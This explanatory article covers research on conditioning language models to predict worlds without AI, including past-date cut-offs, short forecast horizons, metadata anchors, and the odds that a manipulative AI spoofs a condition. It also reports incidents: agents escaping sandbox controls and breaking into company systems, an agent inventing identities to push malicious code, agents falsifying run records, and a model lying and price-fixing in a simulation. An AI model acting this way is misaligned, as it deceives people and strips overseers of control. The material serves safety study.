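# Keeping AI out of the worlds a language model predicts: past dates, short horizons, metadata and camera footage

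## What does it mean to ask a language model about a world without AI?

A large language model is a neural network. In pretraining, the first phase of its training, it is trained on an enormous collection of documents to assign probabilities to whatever text comes next. Most people know these models as chat assistants, but some AI safety researchers have proposed using them to predict what the world's records contain. They would describe a situation to the model and read the documents it predicts people in that situation would write. For example, someone who wanted progress on a hard scientific problem might ask for the paper that a team of human experts would publish after another ten years of work.

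The world a language model predicts may contain other AI systems, and a faithful prediction of that world's documents would include whatever those systems wrote or arranged for others to write. If one of them is powerful and hostile to human interests, the user ends up reading the model's guess at what that system would want them to read. A user can try to avoid this by asking about a world without AI, which might be dated before the technology existed, set only a few days ahead of the present, or tied to a particular place and time by date labels, web addresses or video. These methods differ in how well they keep AI out and in how much useful work the model can still do.

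### Records, hidden states and inference

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It defines a *predictive model* as one whose outputs are its best guess at what its data source would show, given what it has seen so far. It calls the data source a *camera*, even when the data is text. The camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data: people write things, websites publish them, a program scrapes the pages, and engineers filter the result. The model has no access to anything this process misses.

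Text depends on the world that produced it. A newspaper report of a flood depends on the rain, the river and the reporter, so a network that predicts such reports well has to represent all three in some form. Hubinger and colleagues call these things hidden states, because the model is given only the report. They reject the view that a model imitates one author at a time. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a good enough predictor has to represent those too, in less detail the further they are from the author. The date of writing is also a hidden state. Documents in ordinary pretraining do not arrive in chronological order, so the model has to estimate when each one entered the collection.

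A *condition* is anything that the model has to take as given. A prompt is the usual way to impose one. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) can do the same job, and so can the choice of pretraining data. Faced with a condition, the model in effect reasons backwards to the worlds most likely to have produced it, and then forwards to what else those worlds would put on record. The backward step follows Bayes' rule:

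P(world | record) ∝ P(record | world) × P(world)

A world gets more weight if it was plausible to begin with and would readily have produced the record in question. The prediction is a weighted average over these worlds. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a way to think about how a predictor generalises, not as a description of circuits anyone has found in a network.

A model can infer earlier events from later ones. In their example, if we learn that somebody discovers treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that treasure lies under a certain field is one in a thousand. If it does, a newspaper will report a find tomorrow with probability one in ten. If it doesn't, a false report will appear with probability one in a hundred thousand. Given tomorrow's report, a model should put about 91% on the treasure having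 been there all along, and the other 9% on the report being false and the field empty.

A model's inferences also depend on the information it already has. Suppose the condition is that Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be nearer his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, and a model with that and much other information about him might infer that there was an earthquake, because even a very good predictor could not have foreseen one. A condition that looks harmless to its author can therefore change much of what the model infers about the rest of the world.

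### Why the user can supply only observations

The user cannot remove the 9% in the treasure example by asking more firmly, because a prompt can only stipulate a report of treasure, not the treasure itself. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this limit with a case from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A predictor forecasts the feed from a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. In one future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the feed looks the same as before, which means a forecast of the feed doesn't reveal whether the diamond is still there.

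Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to read the predictor's internal account of the vault itself, because anyone who chose actions by looking for forecasts of happy people could easily choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. Hubinger and colleagues assume that nobody has found such a way, and ask what a predictor is still good for. Their answer relies on *observation conditionals*, which are conditions on what a camera records. The user can impose the condition "The feed shows a diamond" but not "There is a diamond in the vault", because the second is a condition on how the world really is.

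The user also cannot impose the condition that there is no powerful AI, and can only supply evidence that makes it likely. In this report, an *observational anchor* is a piece of recorded evidence that fixes which world the model is predicting. Anchors vary in strength. The words "New York Times" at the top of a prompt are weak evidence that the newspaper published what follows, since anybody can type them. A label recording that a scraper found the text at nytimes.com is stronger evidence, though somebody could have faked or misapplied that too. An anchor's strength depends on what the model treats as its camera.

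An early experiment shows that a small anchor can change a model's output substantially but guarantee little about it. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.) The model wrote an essay saying that no single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading, after a research group that works on alignment, and the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presents a full solution. This makes sense for a predictor, since a document with that heading is more likely to claim a solution. But the added words only led the model to claim a solution, and the experimenters couldn't tell from the output whether it was the model's best attempt at one.

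### How AI gets into the answer

A different GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article for Hubinger and colleagues under the heading "The future of AI". When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". By that point in the text, the model seems to have put most of its probability on an AI author. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had fine-tuned this model and may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. An article of that quality does no harm. The worry is *manipulative AI*, a powerful misaligned system inside the predicted world that shapes the records to influence whoever reads the prediction. For example, it might publish safety research that looks excellent but contains a flaw that serves its own ends.

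This matters even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a human researcher who tries their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should act on that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. The problem can also arise when the training data contains no such superintelligence, as long as the model can work out that one might exist.

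Predictions of the real future are dangerous if misaligned AI is likely to appear in it, which is also when people most need the predictor's help. If misaligned AI is unlikely, the predictions are fairly safe, but there is less danger to reduce. A predictor can reduce the danger only if its users can have it predict a world that differs from the one they expect, which is why they would specify a world without AI.

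Predictors cause a further problem even when no AI in the predicted world is hostile. A *self-fulfilling prophecy* is a prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on past stock prices and news. Its owners ask it for the price of a share one year ahead and trade on the answer. A predicted fall leads them to sell, which lowers the price, and a predicted rise leads them to buy, which raises it. More than one answer would therefore prove correct, and which one the model gives affects the world. Recognising the prophecy does not help much, because each holder who hears that the price will fall still does better to sell.

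Ordinary training gives no guidance about which answer to choose. The model's outputs never influenced the historical text it learned from, so training neither rewards nor penalises accounting for its own influence. A model that did account for it, and chose the most accurate answer, would favour predictions that make the world easier to predict. Such worlds are not generally good ones. For example, Hubinger and colleagues note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Keeping the output away from human readers does not fully solve this, because another predictor might anticipate the output and publish its own forecast, which could then influence the world. They therefore think that, to rule out self-fulfilling prophecies, the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all, rather than just no malign AI.

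AI can thus reach the answer by four routes:

1. AI exists at the start. A powerful system is already running when the predicted interval begins, perhaps in a laboratory that has kept quiet about it.
2. AI arises during the predicted interval. Nobody has such a system at the start, but somebody builds one before the date of the document that the user wants.
3. AI text is in the records. The documents that the model learned from, or those it is predicting, include text that AI systems wrote, or that people wrote under an AI's influence.
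4. The predictor's own output acts on the world. People or other predictors respond to the prediction, or to their guess at it, and so change what it was about.

A method that rules out one of these possibilities may not rule out the others. A forecast for next Tuesday leaves little time for anyone to build a new AI system, but it doesn't rule out one that already exists.

### Where the proposals came from

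The strategies grew out of a series of forum posts in summer 2022. In the first, *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) took up a question from Hubinger and imagined a model that remains accurate whatever condition a user gives it. One of his prompts, "Patient Research", describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its income on the alignment problem for two thousand years. In the year 4000 its researchers publish a textbook, later generations check the proofs, and the prompt ends where the contents of the textbook should begin. One commenter worried that the most likely world to fit such an odd description might be one where a deceptive AI had taken over some years earlier and was staging the rest for whoever ran the prediction.

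A second post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022), followed on 18 July. Jose credited the underlying strategy to a pseudonymous writer, Janus, and used a stock-price example to raise the problem of self-fulfilling prophecies. Preliminary tests with GPT-3 had suggested that the model sampled from the ways people might plausibly react to its output, which is much less alarming than searching for a prediction that makes itself true. Jose doubted that stronger models would necessarily do the same. Further posts, including one by James Lucassen and Hubinger, continued until 1 September. The long paper that drew the discussion together is dated 19 January 2023 and appeared in instalments on the forums that February.

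Three kinds of strategy come from this work. The first uses past dates. Developers either train a model only on text from before a chosen *training cut-off*, or ask a model that has read later text about a *counterfactual past*, one that differs from the past in its training data, as "Patient Research" does with its ban in 2000. The second keeps the *forecast horizon* short, which is the time between the last thing the model learns from its condition and the moment whose records it predicts. The 2023 paper describes this as a simple way to make new AI less likely. The third gives the model observations to anchor its predictions. These can be *metadata* (labels that give a document's date and web address, for which Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested a format) or camera footage of the scene, which extends the vault example to models that handle images and video.

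### Are current models predictors at all?

All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose bundle of heuristics and a deceptive agent that predicts well only to stay in training. They thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce the deceptive agent, because the goal of predicting the next word is about as simple as any goal such an agent could have. They were less sure about the effects of training after pretraining, and developers now do far more of it than they did in 2023.

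A base model, which has only been through pretraining, does not answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it may well follow one quiz question with another, and that developers turn it into an assistant in three stages. They first train it on example answers, then on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

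There is an argument that this is still conditioning. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its pretrained probabilities. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that the ideal result of such training gives each text *x* a probability proportional to

p(*x*) × exp(r(*x*)/β)

where p is the pretrained probability, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule above, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues gave the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" to the view that training on human feedback really does yield a predictor under some condition, and judged it plausible but uncertain. Actual training departs from the ideal. Models after reinforcement learning tend to settle on one well-rewarded kind of answer where the formula would spread probability over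 many. Training might also take the machinery by which the model predicts goal-directed people and put it to work directly, and the result would be an agent and no longer a prediction of one.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. Several findings fit this view. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on the characters' traits, which suggests that a model represents the characters and the Assistant with overlapping machinery. And when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file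 and filled in the rest, as a base model might.

Other tests fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning is simply conditioning, which Marks and colleagues call somewhat too strong. In one, a human in the text says that a coin flip will decide whether the AI must solve a probability puzzle or plan the poisoning of a city's water, and the text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. It leaned the same way across 50 variants of the test, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. This is a serious defect for the proposals here, because a coin in a predicted world should land on each side about half the time, and in the fine-tuned model the Assistant's preferences affected events that the Assistant does not control.

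Nobody has settled how much further the growth of reinforcement learning since 2025 has moved models away from prediction. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a dispute in which some researchers find that reinforcement learning adds real ability, while others find that it mostly sharpens what the base model could already produce. The paper's own theoretical result supports the second group in the worst case, where a large improvement on the base model may take exponentially many rewarded attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports evidence for the first group. Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models raised the share of school mathematics problems solved in one try and also the share solved at least once in 32 tries, which sharpening alone would not be expected to raise. Marks and colleagues expect heavier training of this kind to make finished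 models less like their base models, although they did not find that their own account became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025. They leave open whether an agent's goal-seeking comes entirely from the Assistant character. Their example is Claude Opus 4.6, which fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations when told to maximise profit in a simulated business.

Even if the persona view is entirely right, it is of limited help to someone who wants a model to predict a world without AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a finished chat model as "adept at predicting what this Assistant character might say", and the Assistant is an AI, so an ordinary question to the model is already a request for AI-written text. The proposals best fit base models, or models further trained on ordinary records, a kind of training that Hubinger and colleagues regard as more or less a continuation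 of pretraining. If a chat assistant is asked to write as though the year were 1995 and the result is poor, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may be unable to infer the earlier world, or the Assistant's knowledge and preferences may be affecting a prediction that the base model would have made well enough.

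## How can a condition meant to exclude AI make AI more likely?

Someone who wants a prediction of a world without AI will usually describe a world in which something unusual happened, such as a war that destroyed the chip factories or a ban that every government agreed to. A model given records of such an event has to infer how those records came about. They may simply report what happened, or a manipulative AI may already exist in that world and have arranged events so that the records would look this way. The more unusual the description, the more probability the model assigns to the hidden AI.

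Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, suggest why an AI might go to such trouble. A powerful AI could expect people in other possible worlds, where nobody ever built it, to ask their predictors for a thousand years of careful safety research. If the AI makes its own world match that request, a predictor may predict that world and output research the AI wrote. The readers might then build what the text describes, and the AI would gain influence in a world where it never existed. A thousand years of staging would be a small effort for a system that expected to control whole galaxies afterwards. Many AIs might have no interest in this, but as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the danger only requires that some would and that the predictor takes them into account.

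### The odds calculation

The *baseline probability* is the model's probability, before any condition is applied, that a manipulative AI already exists. The *natural probability*, x, is the probability that the condition would be met if no such AI existed. *Spoofing* means that a manipulative AI arranges the records to match the condition, and s is the probability that such an AI, if it exists, would succeed in doing so.

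The calculation is easiest in odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A baseline of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the condition = odds before the condition × s / x

Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the AI foresees the condition and almost always meets it. Then s is about 1, and the condition multiplies the odds by 1/x.

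We can derive these numbers by counting worlds. If the baseline is 1%, a manipulative AI exists in 1,000 of every 100,000 worlds that the model considers equally likely. All of those 1,000 meet the condition, but only the fraction x of the other 99,000 do.

| Natural probability x | Matching worlds without a manipulative AI | Matching worlds with one | Probability of a manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
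| 10% | 9,900 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1% | 990 | 1,000 | about 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | about 91% |

The number of manipulated worlds stays the same in every row. The risk grows because a stricter condition discards more of the natural ones.

The exact wording of any news article is very unlikely, but it is about equally unlikely whether or not a manipulative AI exists, so it cancels out of s/x and doesn't make a prompt fail this test. The ratio then depends on the event that the article reports. The value of x covers every natural route to that event, including routes the user never thought of. For example, if the condition is that unusually good alignment research appears today, the model might infer a world where the whole field is further along and such research is less surprising. Hubinger and colleagues note that this limits how strange the predicted world can become.

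The idea predates the formula. The commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* who suspected that an AI had staged the world of "Patient Research" argued that an unlikely future gets little of its probability from the present world, which everyone in the discussion assumed was safe. More of that probability must then come from other pasts, many of them dangerous. The commenter advised predicting only worlds that are reasonably probable given the present. Someone replied by asking why a world staged by an AI should be more likely than one where people happened to do something odd.

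The answer depends on how unlikely the condition is. "Patient Research" requires at least four unlikely things: its ban, its chip controls, its research budget and its long stability. Suppose each has a natural probability of one in ten, given the ones before it, which is generous. Then x is one in 10,000, and a baseline of 1% becomes 99%. A lower baseline may be fairer, because the prompt starts in 2000, when a powerful AI was much less likely to exist. Even a baseline of 0.01% becomes about 50%.

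### The floor

Suppose the prior probability of a manipulative AI is 1%, and such an AI would always fake the condition. Let x be the probability that the condition is met without one. The two explanations are equally likely when x equals the prior odds of a manipulative AI, which are 1/99, or just over 1%. If x is lower, a manipulative AI is the more likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a limit on how improbable a condition can safely be.

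The baseline also limits how safe any condition on the future can be. If s is 1, s/x is at least 1, because x is a probability. At best, the user can choose a condition that was almost certain to hold anyway, which barely changes the odds. Suppose the user adds articles from good newspapers, dated next year, reporting that no laboratory has built a powerful AI. A hidden AI would benefit from letting the newspapers print them. If such articles would also appear in 90% of worlds without a manipulative AI, the risk rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

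More dramatic conditions do worse. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war, a disaster at the chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare and a steep rise in computing prices. Any of these would slow down anyone building a new AI later in the predicted interval, but none removes an AI that is already running, which could cause the event or fake the reports of it. If a war has a natural probability of 5%, and such an AI would certainly cause or fake one, conditioning on a war raises the probability that the AI exists from 1% to about 17%. The condition helps only if it removes more risk from later AI than it adds from AI that already exists.

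The probabilities in the formula are the model's and may differ from the user's. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the real world contains no manipulative AI, because if it did, the situation would be lost whatever anyone predicted. The model's predictions need not rest on that assumption, and uncertainty about what other AI companies are running in private could by itself make its baseline probability of manipulative AI quite high.

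The user's estimate of the probability of x can also differ from the model's. A user might think a major war fairly likely, while a model that predicts international politics better assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. The condition's probability would then be well below the floor without the user knowing. When the prediction concerns the future, the user can first check what probability the model assigns to the event. Hubinger and colleagues expect this check to be much harder for a counterfactual version of the present.

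An improbable condition also raises the probability of any other explanation that fits every condition equally well. For instance, the model might assign some probability to its training data coming from a simulation run by a future AI. Anything the user conditions on could happen in such a simulation, so an improbable condition makes the simulation more likely. Asking about an earlier date may lower the probability that a manipulative AI already exists, but Hubinger and colleagues see no similar way to lower the probability of a simulation. They would prefer a predictor that treats its camera as one specific physical process and never considers simulated ones. They doubt that conditioning can produce such a predictor, and think that being confident a model is one will probably require tools for inspecting its internals.

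### Asking for better work

A condition can also make AI more likely by requiring work of a quality that people seldom reach, even if it doesn't mention AI or any unusual event. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, the most likely source of such a game was two exceptional human players. By 2022, if the game was strong enough, a computer had almost certainly played it.

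Suppose, for illustration, that computers play 1% of all recorded games in both 1990 and 2022, and that one human game in 10,000 reaches a certain standard in either year. In 1990, one computer game in 100,000 reaches it, so a game of that standard has about a 0.1% chance of coming from a computer. In 2022, half of all computer games reach it, and the chance rises to about 98%. The same condition makes a computer the likely author in 2022 because computers have improved, even though humans reach the standard as often as before.

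The same inference applies to a research paper as to a chess game, except that an AI writing a paper might be deceptive. If the model estimates that people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving alignment within a year, and that an AI would almost certainly succeed, then conditioning on a full solution within a year raises the probability that an AI wrote the paper from 1% to 91%. Progress in AI makes the problem worse because AI systems write more of the world's text, which raises the starting probability that an AI wrote any given document. Better systems also meet a demanding standard more often, so meeting it is stronger evidence that an AI wrote the document.

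If a user asks for something that no conceivable group of people could produce, x is practically zero and the model will almost certainly predict an AI's work. Hubinger and colleagues accept this as a limit on the whole approach. For lesser requests, they advise users not to ask for more than the model can do. A weak model conditioned on a full solution to alignment cannot supply one, but the condition still shifts its prediction towards what an AI would write. They suggest listing conditions from more likely to less likely, measuring output quality at each step, and stopping where it no longer improves.

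Users also cannot avoid the limit by pasting a year of predicted research into the next prompt as a starting point. A year of research that appears overnight is less likely than the same research spread over a year, so x falls each time they do this.

### Would the AI know what to fake?

Most of these figures assume that s is close to 1. In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn remarked on how much depends on this assumption. If the AI has to guess which condition the user will choose, and guesses correctly with probability p, the condition multiplies the odds by p/x. This factor can easily be less than 1, in which case the condition lowers the risk.

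Jermyn thought users could keep p small by drawing up ten equally good strategies and choosing one at random. An AI that worked out the whole list could still do no better than prepare for one of the ten, so p would be at most 0.1. He imagined there might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction.

Lucassen replied with a small example. Suppose some helpful event has a natural probability of 1/4. Conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by four. Now suppose there are four such events, and the user picks one at random. An AI that has prepared one of them matches the user's choice a quarter of the time, which equals the natural probability, so the odds do not change.

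The condition doesn't make the user any safer. The four events must be mutually exclusive, since otherwise the AI could bring about all four and match any choice. Because each has a probability of 1/4, together they cover every possible outcome. One of them was going to happen anyway, so the user would have had the same help with no condition.

Lucassen then lowered the natural probability of each event to 1/8, so that half the time none of them happens. A random choice among the four now multiplies the odds by (1/4)/(1/8), which is 2. Conditioning on the statement "one of these four events happens" gives the same help and also multiplies the odds by 2, because the statement's natural probability is 1/2. More generally, with k exclusive events, each of natural probability x, both methods multiply the odds by 1/(kx). Jermyn accepted the point. Lucassen still wanted a more rigorous proof before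 giving up on random choice, because it might have an advantage in more complicated cases.

This exchange concerns randomness that the user adds, but a manipulative AI might also fail because it doesn't foresee what people in another world will ask or lacks the power to produce the event. If s is 10% and x is 1%, a baseline of 1% rises to about 9% instead of 50%. The floor falls tenfold, to about 0.1%, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If s is smaller than x, the condition becomes evidence against a manipulative AI and the risk drops below the baseline. The claim that no condition on the future can do this therefore depends on the assumption that the AI can spoof the condition almost perfectly.

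That assumption is more plausible for some conditions than for others. An AI could plant a false news story much more easily than it could steer the weather. The strategies are also public, so an AI that has read about them would already know what to stage. But the model's own estimate of s is what matters, so a user cannot simply decide that a particular event would be too hard to fake.

The possibility of tampering can greatly raise a low value of s. Hubinger and colleagues discuss using a random number generator as a remedy for self-fulfilling prophecies. People commit to ignoring the predictor whenever the generator produces a certain number, and the user conditions on that number coming up. Suppose the number has a one in a thousand chance of coming up. If the generator is truly random, no AI can influence it, so s equals x and the condition, though very improbable, doesn't change the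 odds. But the user can only supply a report of the draw. If the model predicts that a manipulative AI would have a 10% chance of hacking the generator, or of fooling the people who run it, then s rises from 0.1% to about 10%, and a 1% baseline becomes about 50%.

### Choosing the least specific condition

Jermyn concluded from the exchange that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their goal. The post already gave similar advice: "Aim for the broadest possible sufficient condition for the outcome you want." Lucassen and Hubinger recommend thinking about specific mechanisms while planning, because this helps in estimating probabilities. The condition itself should leave those mechanisms out, since each added detail lowers x.

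Suppose a user wants a world with too few advanced chips for anyone to train a powerful AI. The user estimates a 2% chance that an earthquake causes such a shortage, 3% for a war and 5% for a trade embargo, and treats these as separate cases, so a shortage is 10% likely overall. If the baseline risk of a manipulative AI is 1%, conditioning on the earthquake raises it to 34%, while conditioning on the shortage itself, whatever its cause, raises it to 9%.

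Jermyn had used this technique in *Conditioning Generative Models* for a different purpose. He wanted to test whether an AI character called Alice was secretly hostile by giving her a believable chance to seize power. The model fills in the most probable details for anything the prompt omits. In his first prompt, all of humanity had committed to handing over its military hardware. In the second, only the leaders of one country had done so, and the model had to supply a reason why they might be so desperate. His last version listed various harms to people and various gains to the AI, joined each list with "or", and required only that such opportunities exist somewhere.

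A broad condition still has to be sufficient to exclude AI. "A severe shortage of chips" includes worlds where the shortage comes too late to stop anyone from building it. Narrowing the condition to exclude those worlds lowers x again, so the user has to judge whether the extra protection is worth the added suspicion.

### Has the baseline risen?

The 1% baseline in these examples is invented, and events in 2026 provided new reasons to revise models' actual baselines. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stated that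 no human had directed these actions and called the incident a "warning shot".

ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes another case, an evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. One agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer on an open-source project to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The institute had switched off some safety filters. It contained the incident within about an hour.

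Evidence also comes from commercial use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents in which AI systems had acted against their users' intentions or concealed what they had done. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over five months, while online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold. The Centre's later analysis found that the overall rise had levelled off, but that the more severe incidents had become about seven times as frequent. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

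A model trained on such reports has direct evidence that AI systems can pursue ends nobody gave them. The reports also show that this can stay private for weeks. OpenAI traced the agents' first unauthorised messages to 12 May and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, ten weeks later. A model trained on public text up to the end of June would have seen nothing about the agents' activity, although it was already under way. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening, which supports the concern that uncertainty about other laboratories could keep the baseline high.

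The incidents are much weaker evidence for an AI that can spoof whatever a user might ask for. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that agents falsified some records of their own runs, but that the cases investigators saw were easy to notice and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The manipulative AI the formula describes would need a lasting interest in whoever reads the prediction, and it would have to keep newspapers, journals and archives consistent, perhaps for years. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and they left enough evidence for investigators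 to reconstruct much of what they did.

The reports may not make it more likely that a hidden AI already exists. Such an AI would have reason to prevent them, because they lead companies to tighten their controls, as OpenAI did afterwards. If the reports are no more likely in a world with a hidden manipulative AI than in one without, they should not raise the probability that one exists. They give the model better evidence of how readily AI systems become misaligned and how well companies contain them. This evidence affects the baseline indirectly, and probably more for a prediction that starts a few years from now than for one that starts today.

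Some observers take a graver view of the incidents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, spoke of "significant loss of control events". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, but an AI could meet that definition without being able to change what the world's records show.

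Even a small rise in the baseline would matter. If these reports raised a model's baseline from 1% to 3%, a condition with a natural probability of 10% would give a risk of about 24% instead of 9%, and the floor would rise to about 3%. None of the researchers measured whether this has happened. A developer could test it by training two models on the same data, except that only one set includes the reports, and comparing the probabilities they assign. Lucassen and Hubinger also consider leaving out of the training data whatever makes a manipulative AI seem likely, though this would make the model less capable. A training cut-off does this by date, so the developer doesn't have to judge each document.

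## What is gained and lost by training only on text from before AI?

Suppose a developer in 2026 trains a model only on text from before 2015 and asks it only about the years from 2015 to 2026. The training data contains nothing about the AI systems of the 2020s, and the years the model predicts are already over, so its answers cannot change them. This is the stricter of the two past-date strategies Hubinger and colleagues describe.

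The strict version gives the user some freedom to choose conditions. Suppose the user supplies newspaper reports of a 2017 treaty that bans large computing clusters. A model trained on later text would have learned that no such treaty existed. The 2015 model's training data contains nothing that contradicts the reports, so the model only has to estimate how likely such a treaty was. However, it learns from less text and can only answer questions about a limited span of years.

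### Which routes does a cut-off close?

A training cut-off helps most against AI that already exists at the start of the predicted interval. With a 2015 cut-off, the baseline becomes the probability that a manipulative AI existed in 2015, which should be far lower than in 2026. The floor falls with it, so the user can set less likely conditions. If, for illustration, the baseline is 1% in 2026 and one in a million in 2015, a condition with a natural probability of one in a thousand raises the 2026 figure to about 91% and the 2015 figure to about 0.1%.

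AI that arises later is harder to rule out. The model has to forecast the years from 2015 to 2026, which the user has lived through, and some of the futures it predicts will contain powerful AI. An earlier cut-off lowers the baseline but lengthens this forecast if the user still wants a document from 2026. The user could ask for an earlier document instead. A model whose text ends in 1930 could predict a physics paper from 1935 with almost no chance that an AI was involved in writing it, but that paper would be little help to anyone working on AI today.

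A cut-off date also keeps AI-written text out of the training data, as long as the documents are dated correctly. It is less effective at keeping AI writers out of the documents the model predicts. A model trained only on human text may still predict that AI writers will exist by 2025, and so attribute a document from that year to one.

The fourth route is the predictor's own influence on the world. If the model only predicts past dates, its answers cannot cause what they describe. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that this protection depends on the model treating those dates as past. If it treats 2015 as the present, it will treat a question about 2016 as an ordinary forecast, which people might read and act on. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with removing other AIs from the predicted world, which should work whether or not the model treats that world as the one it is in.

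A model cannot learn from text written before 2015 that the present is 2026. The developer could put today's date in the prompt, but the date would be only one more observation, and the model might take it for fiction or a misprint.

### What can the model infer from its own existence?

The model may have better evidence of the date. If it recognises that it is a very large neural network trained on web text, and has learned that nobody could build one in 2015, it can infer that the present is later. It can also infer that people later built powerful language models. This evidence would protect the model from self-fulfilling prophecies, but it also makes AI more likely in the world the model predicts.

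Hubinger and colleagues list several things such a model might learn about itself, including its size, its architecture, and the amount and kind of text it was trained on. They worry that it will treat its own existence as fixed and give more probability to histories that lead to it. If the user supplies reports of a chip embargo that should have delayed AI by ten years, the model might predict that somebody got round the embargo, because its predictions assume that somebody built it.

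Asking only about dates before the model was built may not avoid this, because that date can differ from one imagined history to another, and the model may be unsure of it even in the real one. If a developer finishes a model in 2026 and asks it about 2024, the model might predict a history in which it already existed in 2023. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable, because a prediction that would fulfil itself in a world where the model appeared in 2023 need not do so in ours. It would be more dangerous if the model found predictions that fulfil themselves in many worlds.

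A history without this model may still contain similar ones. The model could predict that their answers will resemble its own, and then choose an answer that would come true if they all gave it. This is another reason Hubinger and colleagues want the predicted world to contain no powerful AI of any kind.

How much of this applies depends on whether the model can recognise what it is. The training text of a model with a 2021 cut-off describes large language models, which gives it the concepts it needs, while that of a model with a 1930 cut-off doesn't even mention digital computers. Training either model to act as a chat assistant could give it evidence of what it is, since the assistant's conversations may describe it as an AI.

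### How much of the web does AI write?

The article that a GPT-3.5 model attributed to "an AI writer" was an early sign that AI text might matter for a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues got it on their first attempt, using text-davinci-002 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable next word. When they put "This article was written by" at the top instead of the end, the output was "Sophia", so the model may not have given an AI author a high probability at the start. It may have predicted one at the end because the article looked machine-written, or because a byline at the end was typical of AI articles. When they repeated the test some time later, they got different outputs, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the model.

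AI wrote very little of the web at that time. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of web pages with text that a language model had written or revised. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the open web about once a month. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023, by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that, reaching about 24% in August 2026.

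These figures depend on programs that detect AI text from its style, and these programs make mistakes. Visokay and colleagues combined two of them and corrected for their errors, using texts of known origin and pages that Common Crawl had copied before 2022. They assumed that those early pages contained hardly any AI text, so they partly assumed the low estimate for the early years, but not the later rise.

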